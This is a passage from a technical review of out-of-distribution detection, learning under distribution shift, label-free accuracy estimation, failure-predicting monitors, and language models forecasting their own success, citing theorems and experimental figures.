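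| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex with no probability piled up on its edge | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even if its size is limited |

If no unfamiliar input lies within a known distance τ of a familiar one, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as the number of training examples grows. If the familiar region has a maximum size, a fixed number of training examples will cover nearly all of it.

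"Smoothly" here means Hölder continuity, which limits how much the density p can differ between nearby points: |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ, where C and γ are known constants. Such a density can't jump from zero to a high value, which means that few inputs of one kind can lie right beside the other kind.

If the region of familiar inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, a detector can safely accept everything between its training examples. But if 99% of familiar inputs lie on the rim of a disc, this detector will reject at least 99% of familiar inputs, because joining any finite number of examples produces a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners.

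Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem for detection. No fixed sample size is enough if arbitrarily large sets of inputs could divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way, with any probabilities within each part. They suggest that practical detectors do better than the theory predicts because real data are well behaved and nobody chooses the test cases adversarially. That is plausible, but a developer must know the distance τ beforehand and can't measure it with only familiar inputs.

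Some detectors keep adjusting to unlabelled inputs after release, but they still face this problem. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes two worlds that produce the same stream of inputs. The odd-looking inputs are familiar ones that have drifted in the first world, and truly unfamiliar ones in the second. A method that limits false alarms in the first must miss some of the unfamiliar inputs in the second, unless it has labels or makes an extra assumption.

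### A learner that may refuse

Another approach is to let the learner see unlabelled inputs from the new distribution and refuse to produce a model if they look too different. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define this precisely. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs, and either rejects or returns a model. It must meet two requirements, each with high probability:

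- Soundness: if it accepts, the model's error on the new distribution is at most a chosen level ε.
- Completeness: if the training inputs and the new inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always refusing. The definition does allow it to refuse when a shift is harmless.

One of their algorithms compares the training and new inputs by their moments, which are averages of the input values, their squares, products of pairs and so on. If any moment differs too much, the algorithm rejects the new inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs must also be close on the new ones.

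A different algorithm works for models that separate two classes with a flat boundary through the origin. The training data narrow down where the boundary can be, so the remaining candidate boundaries classify inputs differently only within a thin wedge. The algorithm then checks that few of the new inputs fall inside the wedge.

These algorithms make no assumption about the new inputs, but they need the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that efficient learning requires some such restriction even with flat boundaries, given standard beliefs about which problems are computationally hard. It also shows that, without assumptions about the distributions, an efficient method for rejecting whole batches can be converted into an efficient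 method for rejecting individual inputs, and vice versa.

Some classes of rules require too many samples for any such learner to be practical, even with convenient training data. Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test samples, once d is large, for yes-or-no rules on d binary inputs where switching an input on can never turn a yes into a no. With 1,000 inputs, that would be about a trillion samples.

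### The joint error term

The soundness requirement above assumes that some rule in the class is perfect on both distributions. If there is no such rule, the guarantee has to include the joint error, λ:

λ = the lowest value, over all rules f in the class, of (training error of f + error of f on the new distribution)

If one rule is wrong on 2% of training inputs and 3% of new inputs, and no other rule has a lower total, λ is 5%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard bound for any model:

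error on new inputs ≤ training error + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy is the largest amount by which the model's disagreement with any one rule in the class increases from the training inputs to the new ones. Estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs, though the computation can be very slow. In general, nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new distribution.

Klivans and colleagues prove that λ can't be removed, using a version of the two-rules argument in which no input is unfamiliar. In both cases, the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. In the first, the correct answers are also the same, so λ is 0. In the second, every correct answer is reversed, so every rule gets each input wrong under either the training answers or the new ones, and λ is 1.

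The learner never sees the new answers, so it receives the same data in both cases. Completeness requires it to accept, and soundness in the unreversed case requires its model to be nearly perfect. In the reversed case, that model is wrong almost every time. The guarantee still holds, because a bound that includes λ = 1 allows an error rate of 100%. The researchers call the example contrived, but it shows that a learner can correctly certify that the inputs match without being able to tell whether the correct answers have changed.

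Stavropoulos removes the training error from the bound by choosing a model that satisfies a different requirement. For every rule in the class, the model's rate of disagreement with that rule on the new inputs must not exceed the rule's error rate in training by more than a small margin. The model's error on the new distribution is then at most λ plus that margin. If there is no shift and the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, λ is 10%. In that case, the earlier guarantee for learners that may refuse allows an error of about 15%, and the new one about 10%.

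### Extending the guarantee to neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from yes-or-no answers to numerical predictions by neural networks. If the learner accepts, its root-mean-square error is at most the best training error plus λ plus ε, where the best training error and λ are also measured as root-mean-square errors. This holds for any distribution of new inputs, as long as extreme values are rare enough in the training distribution.

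For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (which turn any number into a value between 0 and 1), the running time grows polynomially if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. For deeper networks with more general units, the bound on running time is exponential, and each extra layer doubles part of the exponent.

The method needs one assumption about the new distribution, a limit on how large its correct answers tend to be. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some such limit is necessary. A single rare input with an enormous correct answer can make the average squared error arbitrarily large, and a sample of unlabelled inputs would not reveal it.

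The learner fits its own model with a form of polynomial regression, so the guarantee doesn't apply to networks already trained by ordinary means, such as large language models.

### Shifts that leave no trace in the text

Reversed answers are an extreme case of a problem that occurs in ordinary language data. The right answer can depend on facts a model cannot see, and those facts may be distributed differently in the new data. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two sources of this problem. Some facts are outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others are in the text, where a human reader would notice them, but are lost when the model turns the text into numbers.

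The usual correction for a shift in distribution is to reweight the training examples. Suppose a classifier judges whether product reviews are positive, and it is wrong on 20% of reviews by teenagers and 2% of the rest. Teenagers wrote 10% of the training reviews, so the overall error is 3.8%. They write 60% of the reviews the classifier is used on. If the writers' ages are known, we can weight each teenager's review by 6 (60% divided by 10%) and each other review by 0.44 (40% divided by 90%), which gives the correct error of 12.8%. But if age is unrecorded and the model's features don't distinguish the two groups' reviews, every weight will be 1 and the estimate will stay at 3.8%.

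Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong such an estimate can be:

|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

σ measures how badly the visible features predict the model's losses, and ν measures how uneven the weights are. Both can be calculated from the data. C_Y measures how much the missing variables would improve predictions of the losses, C_D measures how much they would help explain the shift, and ρ measures how strongly those two effects are correlated. These three can't be calculated without the missing variables, so an analyst has to choose plausible values, for example by hiding a known variable and measuring its effect.

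The researchers tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model, using school competition problems from the MATH dataset and altered versions of them. One altered set changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning required. The standard correction overestimated performance on both sets, and by more when the reasoning had changed. Adding the bias limit, with large enough values for the unknown terms, brought the estimate down to the true performance. However, the researchers already had the answers to the altered problems, so they could see how large those values had to be.

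They also trained models to do well in the worst case that the limit allows. On sentences rated for how positive they sound, this improved performance on the new distribution most when the product ρC_YC_D was about 0.8. On hate speech, with training comments from Reddit and new ones from another site, Gab, the best value was only about 0.06. Raising the product above those values, which assumes more hidden shift, made performance worse.

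### Rice's theorem

So far the obstacle has been missing information, but even with complete information, no analyser could predict every program's failures. A program's source code contains everything that determines its output for a given input. Yet Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no program can examine every possible program and always correctly determine whether it has that property.

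The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a program that could perfectly check the property "returns the correct length of February for every year". To test whether some program P stops, they could write a new program that runs P, ignores its result and then returns the correct length of February. The new program is correct if P stops and incorrect if P runs forever, because then it never returns an answer. Checking the new program would therefore show whether P stops, and this would work for any P, which Turing proved impossible. An AI model that reviews code is also a program, so the theorem applies to it however capable it becomes.

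The theorem still allows many kinds of checker. A checker can be right about every program it judges if it is allowed to return "don't know" for some, as a solver does when it runs out of time. A checker could also be right about 99% of the programs people actually write. The theorem also doesn't apply to a restricted set of programs that always stop and take finitely many inputs, since someone could in principle try every input. One pass through a trained image classifier is such a program, although trying all 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images is impossible in practice.

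The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. It's still possible to prove some programs correct by using their specific features, such as the 400-year cycle in a leap-year function.

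## Flagging unfamiliar inputs and estimating accuracy without labels

The learnability theorems rule out a detector that recognises every kind of unfamiliar input, but a detector could still work well on the inputs a system actually receives. Most practical detectors compute a score from a trained classifier's outputs or internal activations and flag any input whose score is too low. Other methods estimate what share of an unlabelled batch the classifier will get wrong.

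### Two scores for a single input

A classifier produces a number, called a logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks gives one photograph logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the largest probability is 54.6/58.3, or 94%. If another photograph gets logits of 1.5, 1.2 and 1, the largest probability is 43%. A detector with a threshold of 70% would accept the first photograph and flag the second.

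Mahalanobis distance uses the features, which are the numbers that the network computes in the layer just before the logits. The detector needs the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. An input with features e gets the score:

s = −(lowest value, over all classes c, of (e − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)ᵀ)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, and two classes have averages at (0, 0) and (10, 0). An input at (4, 0) and another at (0, 4) are both 4 units from the nearest average. Dividing the squared distance by the variance in that direction gives 16/4 = 4 for the first and 16/1 = 16 for the second. The second input is more unusual because training examples rarely lie that far from the average in that direction, so a detector with a cut-off of 9 would flag only that one.

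*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists six scores that flag unfamiliar inputs using a classifier's outputs, and five methods that alter the classifier's features before scoring, for example by clipping very large activations.

### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither kind of score measures what users want to know, which is whether an input came from the training distribution. Softmax probability reflects the classifier's confidence in its choice among known labels, and Mahalanobis distance reflects how far the input's features are from those of the training data. Nothing in a classifier's training requires it to learn features that would show whether an input came from the training distribution.

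A classifier trained on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those three classes. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a similar test, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

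A classifier with only two or three classes is easy to find fault with, so Li and colleagues also tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used three sets of unfamiliar images, including one of textures and one of plant and animal species. For each pairing of classifier and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never gets the unfamiliar images in advance, so they used the oracle's performance to estimate the best that any feature-based method could achieve.

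Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a detector with a curved one might get more out of the same features. But the result shows that much of the information needed is missing from the features or hard to extract.

Another experiment tested whether detectors use the information available in the features. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, so irrelevant features had been obscuring useful ones. However, the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to choose how many directions to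 keep. In one network, the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on the other two.

Softmax probability can be low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier reasonably divides its probability among several labels, and the score separates these familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also often assign one label a high probability when shown pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes. Across 14 models and the three unfamiliar sets, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. For the largest model, the figure was 45% to 56%, depending on the set.

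Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies:

- Training the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection of most new classes. But it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs like the examples in it. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines that used cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
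- Measuring disagreement among plausible versions of a model became less useful as the training set grew, because more data left fewer plausible versions to disagree.

Modelling the training distribution directly seems more principled, since an unfamiliar input should have a low probability under it, but the result depends on how finely the model divides the data. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly will assign a typical dog a much lower probability than a typical cat, and this difference doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs such as airplanes.

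### Reasons to use them anyway

Even if most of this criticism is right, there are good reasons to use these scores. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) points out that adding a score to a finished classifier requires no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs, and leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. Catching a third of unfamiliar images while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones is better than catching none. But at those rates, if only 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, about 6% of the flagged inputs will actually be unfamiliar.

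The scores also tend to improve as classifiers become more accurate. *One Model, Many Behaviors* cites three earlier studies that found this, and Li and colleagues found the same trend across 54 models. Among the more accurate models, though, detection depended more on their pretraining data. Some of the best had trained on the larger collection from which the "unfamiliar" images came, so those images were not really new to them.

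Researchers have also tried to fix these weaknesses. In *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the classifier's own weights to find the directions that matter for its known classes, a method that needs no training data. This reduces the effect of irrelevant features, but the directions that separate cats from trucks still won't separate cats from dogs. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for combining several scores because unfamiliar inputs are too varied for one. When Li and colleagues added a softmax score to a Mahalanobis score, the combination helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets.

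The criticism is a convincing argument against relying on these scores for inputs nobody has anticipated, but it is weaker when a developer knows roughly which unfamiliar inputs to expect and can measure how well a score detects them.

### Unfamiliar inputs that cause no failure

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably predict failures, because a classifier can correctly label a dog in a raincoat and mislabel an ordinary dog. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2024) stresses this difference between unfamiliar inputs and inputs the classifier gets wrong.

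*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports what share of the people in different sets of images were found by YOLOv8, an object detector. It found 64.3% in ordinary photographs like those it had trained on, 66.1% in images with rain, snow or fog, and only 9.5% in images of tattoos. These sets contain different scenes, so the comparison is rough. An alarm that flagged every unfamiliar image would have been valuable for the tattoos but mostly a nuisance in bad weather. It would also have missed the failures in ordinary photographs, where the detector overlooked more than a third of the people.

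Good design can make the two goals conflict. Developers choose network designs and training methods that help a classifier give the same answer when an object moves across the picture or the lighting changes. The better this works, the harder it is to detect these changes from the classifier's outputs.

### Predicting a missed person

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore built a monitor, KGFP, that predicts the failure itself. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it and safe otherwise, then trained the monitor on these labels. It works in four steps:

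1. YOLOv8 processes the image, and the monitor takes its internal activations at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
2. A general-purpose vision model called DINO, which learned from images without labels, processes the same image separately.
3. Small trained networks convert each model's output into a list of 64 numbers.
4. The monitor measures the angle between the two lists. A small angle means that the image is probably safe, and a large one means that YOLOv8 has probably missed someone.

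The researchers chose this measure because two random lists of 64 numbers are usually close to perpendicular, so if either model produces nonsense, the likely result is a warning.

On 2,693 ordinary photographs, the monitor distinguished safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.525 to 0.543 for three standard out-of-distribution scores. The researchers set the monitor to reject no more than about 5% of safe images. YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% across all images. Using the standard scores to reject images instead raised this figure to only about 65%.

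Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because their monitor was trained on labelled failures and the standard scores were not. A fairer comparison is with a version that used the same labels and both models but replaced the angle with an ordinary trained network. It reached 83.7%, so the angle contributed less than one percentage point. A monitor that used the labels but only DINO's output reached 69.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on failures with access to the detector's own activations.

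The monitor was much weaker on unfamiliar images. The researchers kept the same threshold and tried six new types of image, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos. In the images the monitor accepted as safe, YOLOv8 had found an average of 34.2% of the people, so it had missed about two-thirds of them. The average was 29.1% without the monitor and 32.8% with the best standard score. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the figure is also 85% for new types of image, but their detailed results contradict this.

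The figures also leave out people in rejected images, and a human or a backup system would have to handle those images. Running DINO on every image takes time, which matters in a moving car.

### A network that predicts another's mistakes

Han and Zhang applied a similar approach to image classification. They call the network under examination the mentee and the one that predicts its mistakes the mentor. The mentor sees the same image as the mentee but not the mentee's answer. It predicts both the probability the mentee will assign to each class and whether the mentee will be right. The mentor's training focuses first on imitating the mentee and then on predicting its mistakes.

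The researchers compared three sources of mistakes for the mentor to learn from: ordinary images, images with added noise or blur, and adversarial images, which have tiny changes calculated to make the mentee fail. Adversarial images worked best. Han and Zhang suggest that these images lie close to the boundaries between the mentee's classes, so the mentor can learn from them where the mentee's answers change. Small changes also worked better than large ones. On one dataset, mentors trained on the smallest changes were 74.3% accurate, compared with 49.7% for those trained on the largest.

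The best mentor was trained only on images with small adversarial changes. It was tested on ImageNet photographs, both original and with several kinds and strengths of corruption or attack. Its score is the average of its accuracy on the mentee's right answers and its accuracy on the wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%. The mentor scored 70.4%, compared with 66.7% for the best existing method and 65.1% for a simple threshold on maximum softmax probability. Training a second large network therefore gained about five percentage points over the softmax threshold, which takes almost no extra computation.

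Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and a mentor is 70% accurate on both the right and the wrong answers. The mentor will catch 140 of the mistakes and miss 60. It will also wrongly flag 240 of the 800 correct answers, so more than 6 in 10 of its flags will be false.

Mentors trained on one type of network predicted the mistakes of another type almost as well. This suggests that they mostly learn which images are hard for networks in general. That makes a mentor easier to reuse, but less likely to catch a fault specific to one model. Han and Zhang use "out-of-domain" to mean corrupted versions of familiar images, so the tests included no new classes. On one set with heavy noise, a mentor's accuracy fell to 47.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

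### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Predicting how many answers are wrong can be easier than predicting which ones, because mistakes about individual answers can cancel out. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence: if its highest softmax probability for each input averages 80%, the estimated accuracy is 80%. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated on the new inputs, but classifiers calibrated on familiar data often become overconfident when the data change.

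*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's error rate on new inputs using labels only for familiar data. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of a familiar test set. The user finds the confidence level that 10% of those familiar inputs fall below, say 62%. If 25% of the new inputs fall below 62%, the predicted error rate is 25%.

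The estimate is exact whenever the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it, so the inputs below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. Suppose 250 of 1,000 new inputs fall below the threshold, and the classifier gets 100 of those 250 right. If 100 of the answers above the threshold are wrong, there are 150 + 100 = 250 errors, and the estimate of 25% is correct. If 300 of the answers above the threshold are wrong, the true error rate is 45%, but the method still predicts 25% because it cannot distinguish confident errors from confident right answers.

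Garg and colleagues tested the method on many kinds of shift, after calibrating each classifier's confidence on familiar data. On natural shifts from ImageNet, such as a newly collected set of photographs, the best version's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when average confidence was used as the estimate.

The method did much worse when familiar classes contained new subgroups, as when a classifier that learned "dog" from some breeds is tested on others. Across four datasets of this kind, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. That was still better than using the classifier's average confidence as the estimate, which was off by 22 to 30 points.

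The researchers also analysed a toy problem with one reliable clue and one spurious one. They proved that the method remains accurate when the spurious clue becomes more or less common. But if the reliable clue's range shrinks, so that clear-cut cases disappear, the method can overestimate accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another method compares several models. Earlier work had found that, for many shifts, plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data gives a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the same is often true of agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. For neural networks, the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept, so researchers can estimate accuracy on new data from agreement, which they can measure without labels.

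The lines are straight only after a transformation called the probit, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches out values near 0% and 100%. The simplest version of the method has three steps:

1. For each pair of models, measure agreement on the familiar data and on the new data.
2. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b.
3. Put a model's accuracy on familiar data into the same equation to estimate its accuracy on new data.

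For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of small photographs, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A model that is 95% accurate on familiar data has a probit of 1.645. For the new data, the line predicts a probit of 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, or an accuracy of 88.6%. The true accuracy line for the same data, which requires labels, gives 87.9%.

Baek and colleagues compared a refined version with average thresholded confidence. The table shows each method's average error in percentage points, and R², which measures how closely the agreement data follow a line (1 is a perfect fit).

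| New data | R² of agreement line | Error using agreement | Error using thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 photographs | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2 photographs | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

The main advantage of the agreement method is that users can often tell without labels when it is unreliable. For the wildlife and tissue images, for example, the agreement data were visibly scattered. But the estimates can be wrong even when the agreement line fits well. The line for CIFAR-10.2 fitted almost perfectly, yet its slope was 0.839, compared with 0.768 for the accuracy line, and the estimates were off by nearly four points.

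This method can also fail when the models share a confident error. Models that had all learned the every-fourth-year rule would wrongly agree, probably with high confidence, that 2100 is a leap year. Models trained on the same data are especially likely to share such errors.

The line can also break down because models with similar accuracy on familiar data respond very differently to a shift. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe shifts where models with 92% to 95% accuracy on familiar data ranged from 10% to 50% on the new data. The lines usually reappeared if they first adapted each model to the new inputs without labels, for example by adjusting some internal settings to make its predictions more confident. On images with added noise, adaptation cut the average error of the accuracy estimates from 11.99 points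 to 2.34. However, the improved estimates apply to the adapted models, so a developer can't use them to judge how the original ones would have done.

### One set of inputs, two error rates

Garg and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Knowing the familiar distribution perfectly, including its labels, and exactly how often each new input occurs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. That also requires an assumption strong enough to determine the right answer for each new input, or at least how likely each answer is. In general, estimating a classifier's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

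For example, suppose half the patients at one hospital have a disease. A test is positive for 90% of patients who have the disease and 30% of those who don't, and a classifier diagnoses the disease whenever the test is positive. The classifier is wrong for 20% of patients. Overall, 60% of tests are positive, and 75% of patients who test positive have the disease, compared with 12.5% of those who test negative.

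At a second hospital, only 36% of tests are positive, and nobody knows the true diagnoses. There are two possible explanations:

- The disease may be rarer there, affecting 10% of patients, while the test behaves as before. The classifier then misses 1% of all patients and wrongly diagnoses 27%, so its error rate is 28%. This is called label shift.
- Fewer patients may have whatever makes the test positive, while a positive or negative result means the same as before. The error rate is then 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5%, or 17%. This is covariate shift.

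The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method that correctly gives 28% for the first explanation must be wrong for the second. Knowing which kind of shift has happened would show which estimate is right, but that knowledge has to come from outside the data, for example from a doctor who knows that the second hospital screens healthy people.

### Later estimators and language models

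Some newer estimators also use how a classifier spreads its answers across the classes. After a shift, a classifier may confidently assign nearly everything to a few of them, and confidence alone won't reveal this. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 estimators, and the best overall was one called the nuclear norm. It starts with a table P that has a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of k classes, filled with the classifier's probabilities. The score is:

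(sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

The singular values measure how strongly the rows of the table point in different directions. With four inputs and two classes, a classifier scores 0.71 if it is certain every input belongs to the first class, 1 if it is certain two inputs belong to each class, and 0.5 if it gives 50% to both classes for every input. Average confidence would be 100% in the first two cases.

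Deng and colleagues measured how closely each score tracked true accuracy across many altered test sets. The nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.984, compared with 0.891 for average thresholded confidence. The gap was widest for one ImageNet classifier on corrupted images, where the R² values were 0.967 and 0.409. Average thresholded confidence did slightly better on a set of corruptions that imitate real camera effects such as fog and motion blur, with an average R² of 0.985 compared with 0.975.

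These figures show how closely a score follows accuracy, but they don't measure how far an estimated accuracy is from the true one. To convert a nuclear norm of 0.8, for example, into an estimated accuracy, a user needs to fit a line to labelled examples of other shifts. Deng and colleagues fitted their line to artificially corrupted images with known labels, and several sets of real photographs fell close to it.

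The nuclear norm also implicitly assumes that the new inputs are spread fairly evenly across the classes. It became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. Average confidence was worse overall but remained reliable in that test. The comparison assumed that the new data contained no new classes.

Most of this work concerns images. Garg and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small language model they trained as a classifier. Thresholded confidence gave estimates of its accuracy that were off by about 1.6 points on product reviews and about 7 points on online comments. Deng and colleagues tested models that match images with text, but no models that generate text.

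These methods are hard to extend to models that write free text. The nuclear norm needs a fixed list of classes, and counting identical outputs would understate how often two models agree, because they can give the same correct answer in different words. Mathematics problems with a single final answer avoid this second difficulty, though Lin and colleagues used reweighting rather than these methods for their estimates for GPT-4.1 on such problems.

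## Asking a model to forecast its own failures

Unlike the classifiers above, a model that writes free text can answer questions about itself. A user can ask how likely it is to get a task right, or how it will behave, for example whether it will abandon a correct answer when someone disagrees. These two kinds of prediction need separate evidence, because a model could be good at judging which tasks are hard and still be poor at predicting its own behavior.

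### Training a model to rate its own knowledge

In an early attempt at the first question, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate, before answering a question, their chance of getting it right (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). They added an output to the network that gives a probability instead of a word. For each question in a large trivia collection, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which taught the new output to give about 67%.

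The largest model was well calibrated on trivia questions it had not trained on. The researchers then tested it on other kinds of task and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python. Neither version had trained on the school maths problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
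|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The ability to rank questions partly carried over to new tasks, but the probabilities often did not. On the missing-word task, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. On the maths problems, training on more tasks turned a mostly underconfident model into an overconfident one. The forecaster is itself a trained model, so a change in the inputs can make its forecasts less accurate too.

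Some of what the model learned generalised sensibly. It estimated an 18% chance that it could correctly name the state that set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. When the researchers placed an article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%, although they had never trained the model to use reference material.

### Hard for everyone, or hard for this model

A good AUROC doesn't show that a model has information about its own abilities, because the model could get one by estimating how hard each question would be for any model. To distinguish these explanations, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design trained on different text. There were 650 test questions that only the first model could answer and 826 that only the second could. Each model gave an average probability about 6 percentage points higher to the questions only it could answer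 than to those only the other could.

They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. The second model predicted the first one's right answers as well as the first did itself, with an AUROC of 0.863 in both cases. The second model predicted its own right answers slightly better than the first model did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. Most of the signal therefore came from the questions. That is enough to tell a user which answers to check, but it gives little warning of faults specific to one model. Han and Zhang's mentor networks had the same weakness.

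### Bets on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, without training them to make such forecasts. The models attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

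In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline contracts for similar tasks, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers picked tasks so that each model could do half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and learned the result of each one it accepted.

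Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Sonnet made money by turning down the tasks it rated lowest, although it got no better at telling the tasks apart. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, even after failing half the time. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so their poor decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

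### Longer jobs

Agents that work on real software take many steps, and a user might want a forecast before, during or after the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts at all three points on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software that average 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model did the work and another estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the second copy could read the task and the code but not run anything. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. In a variant of this review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success.

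| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
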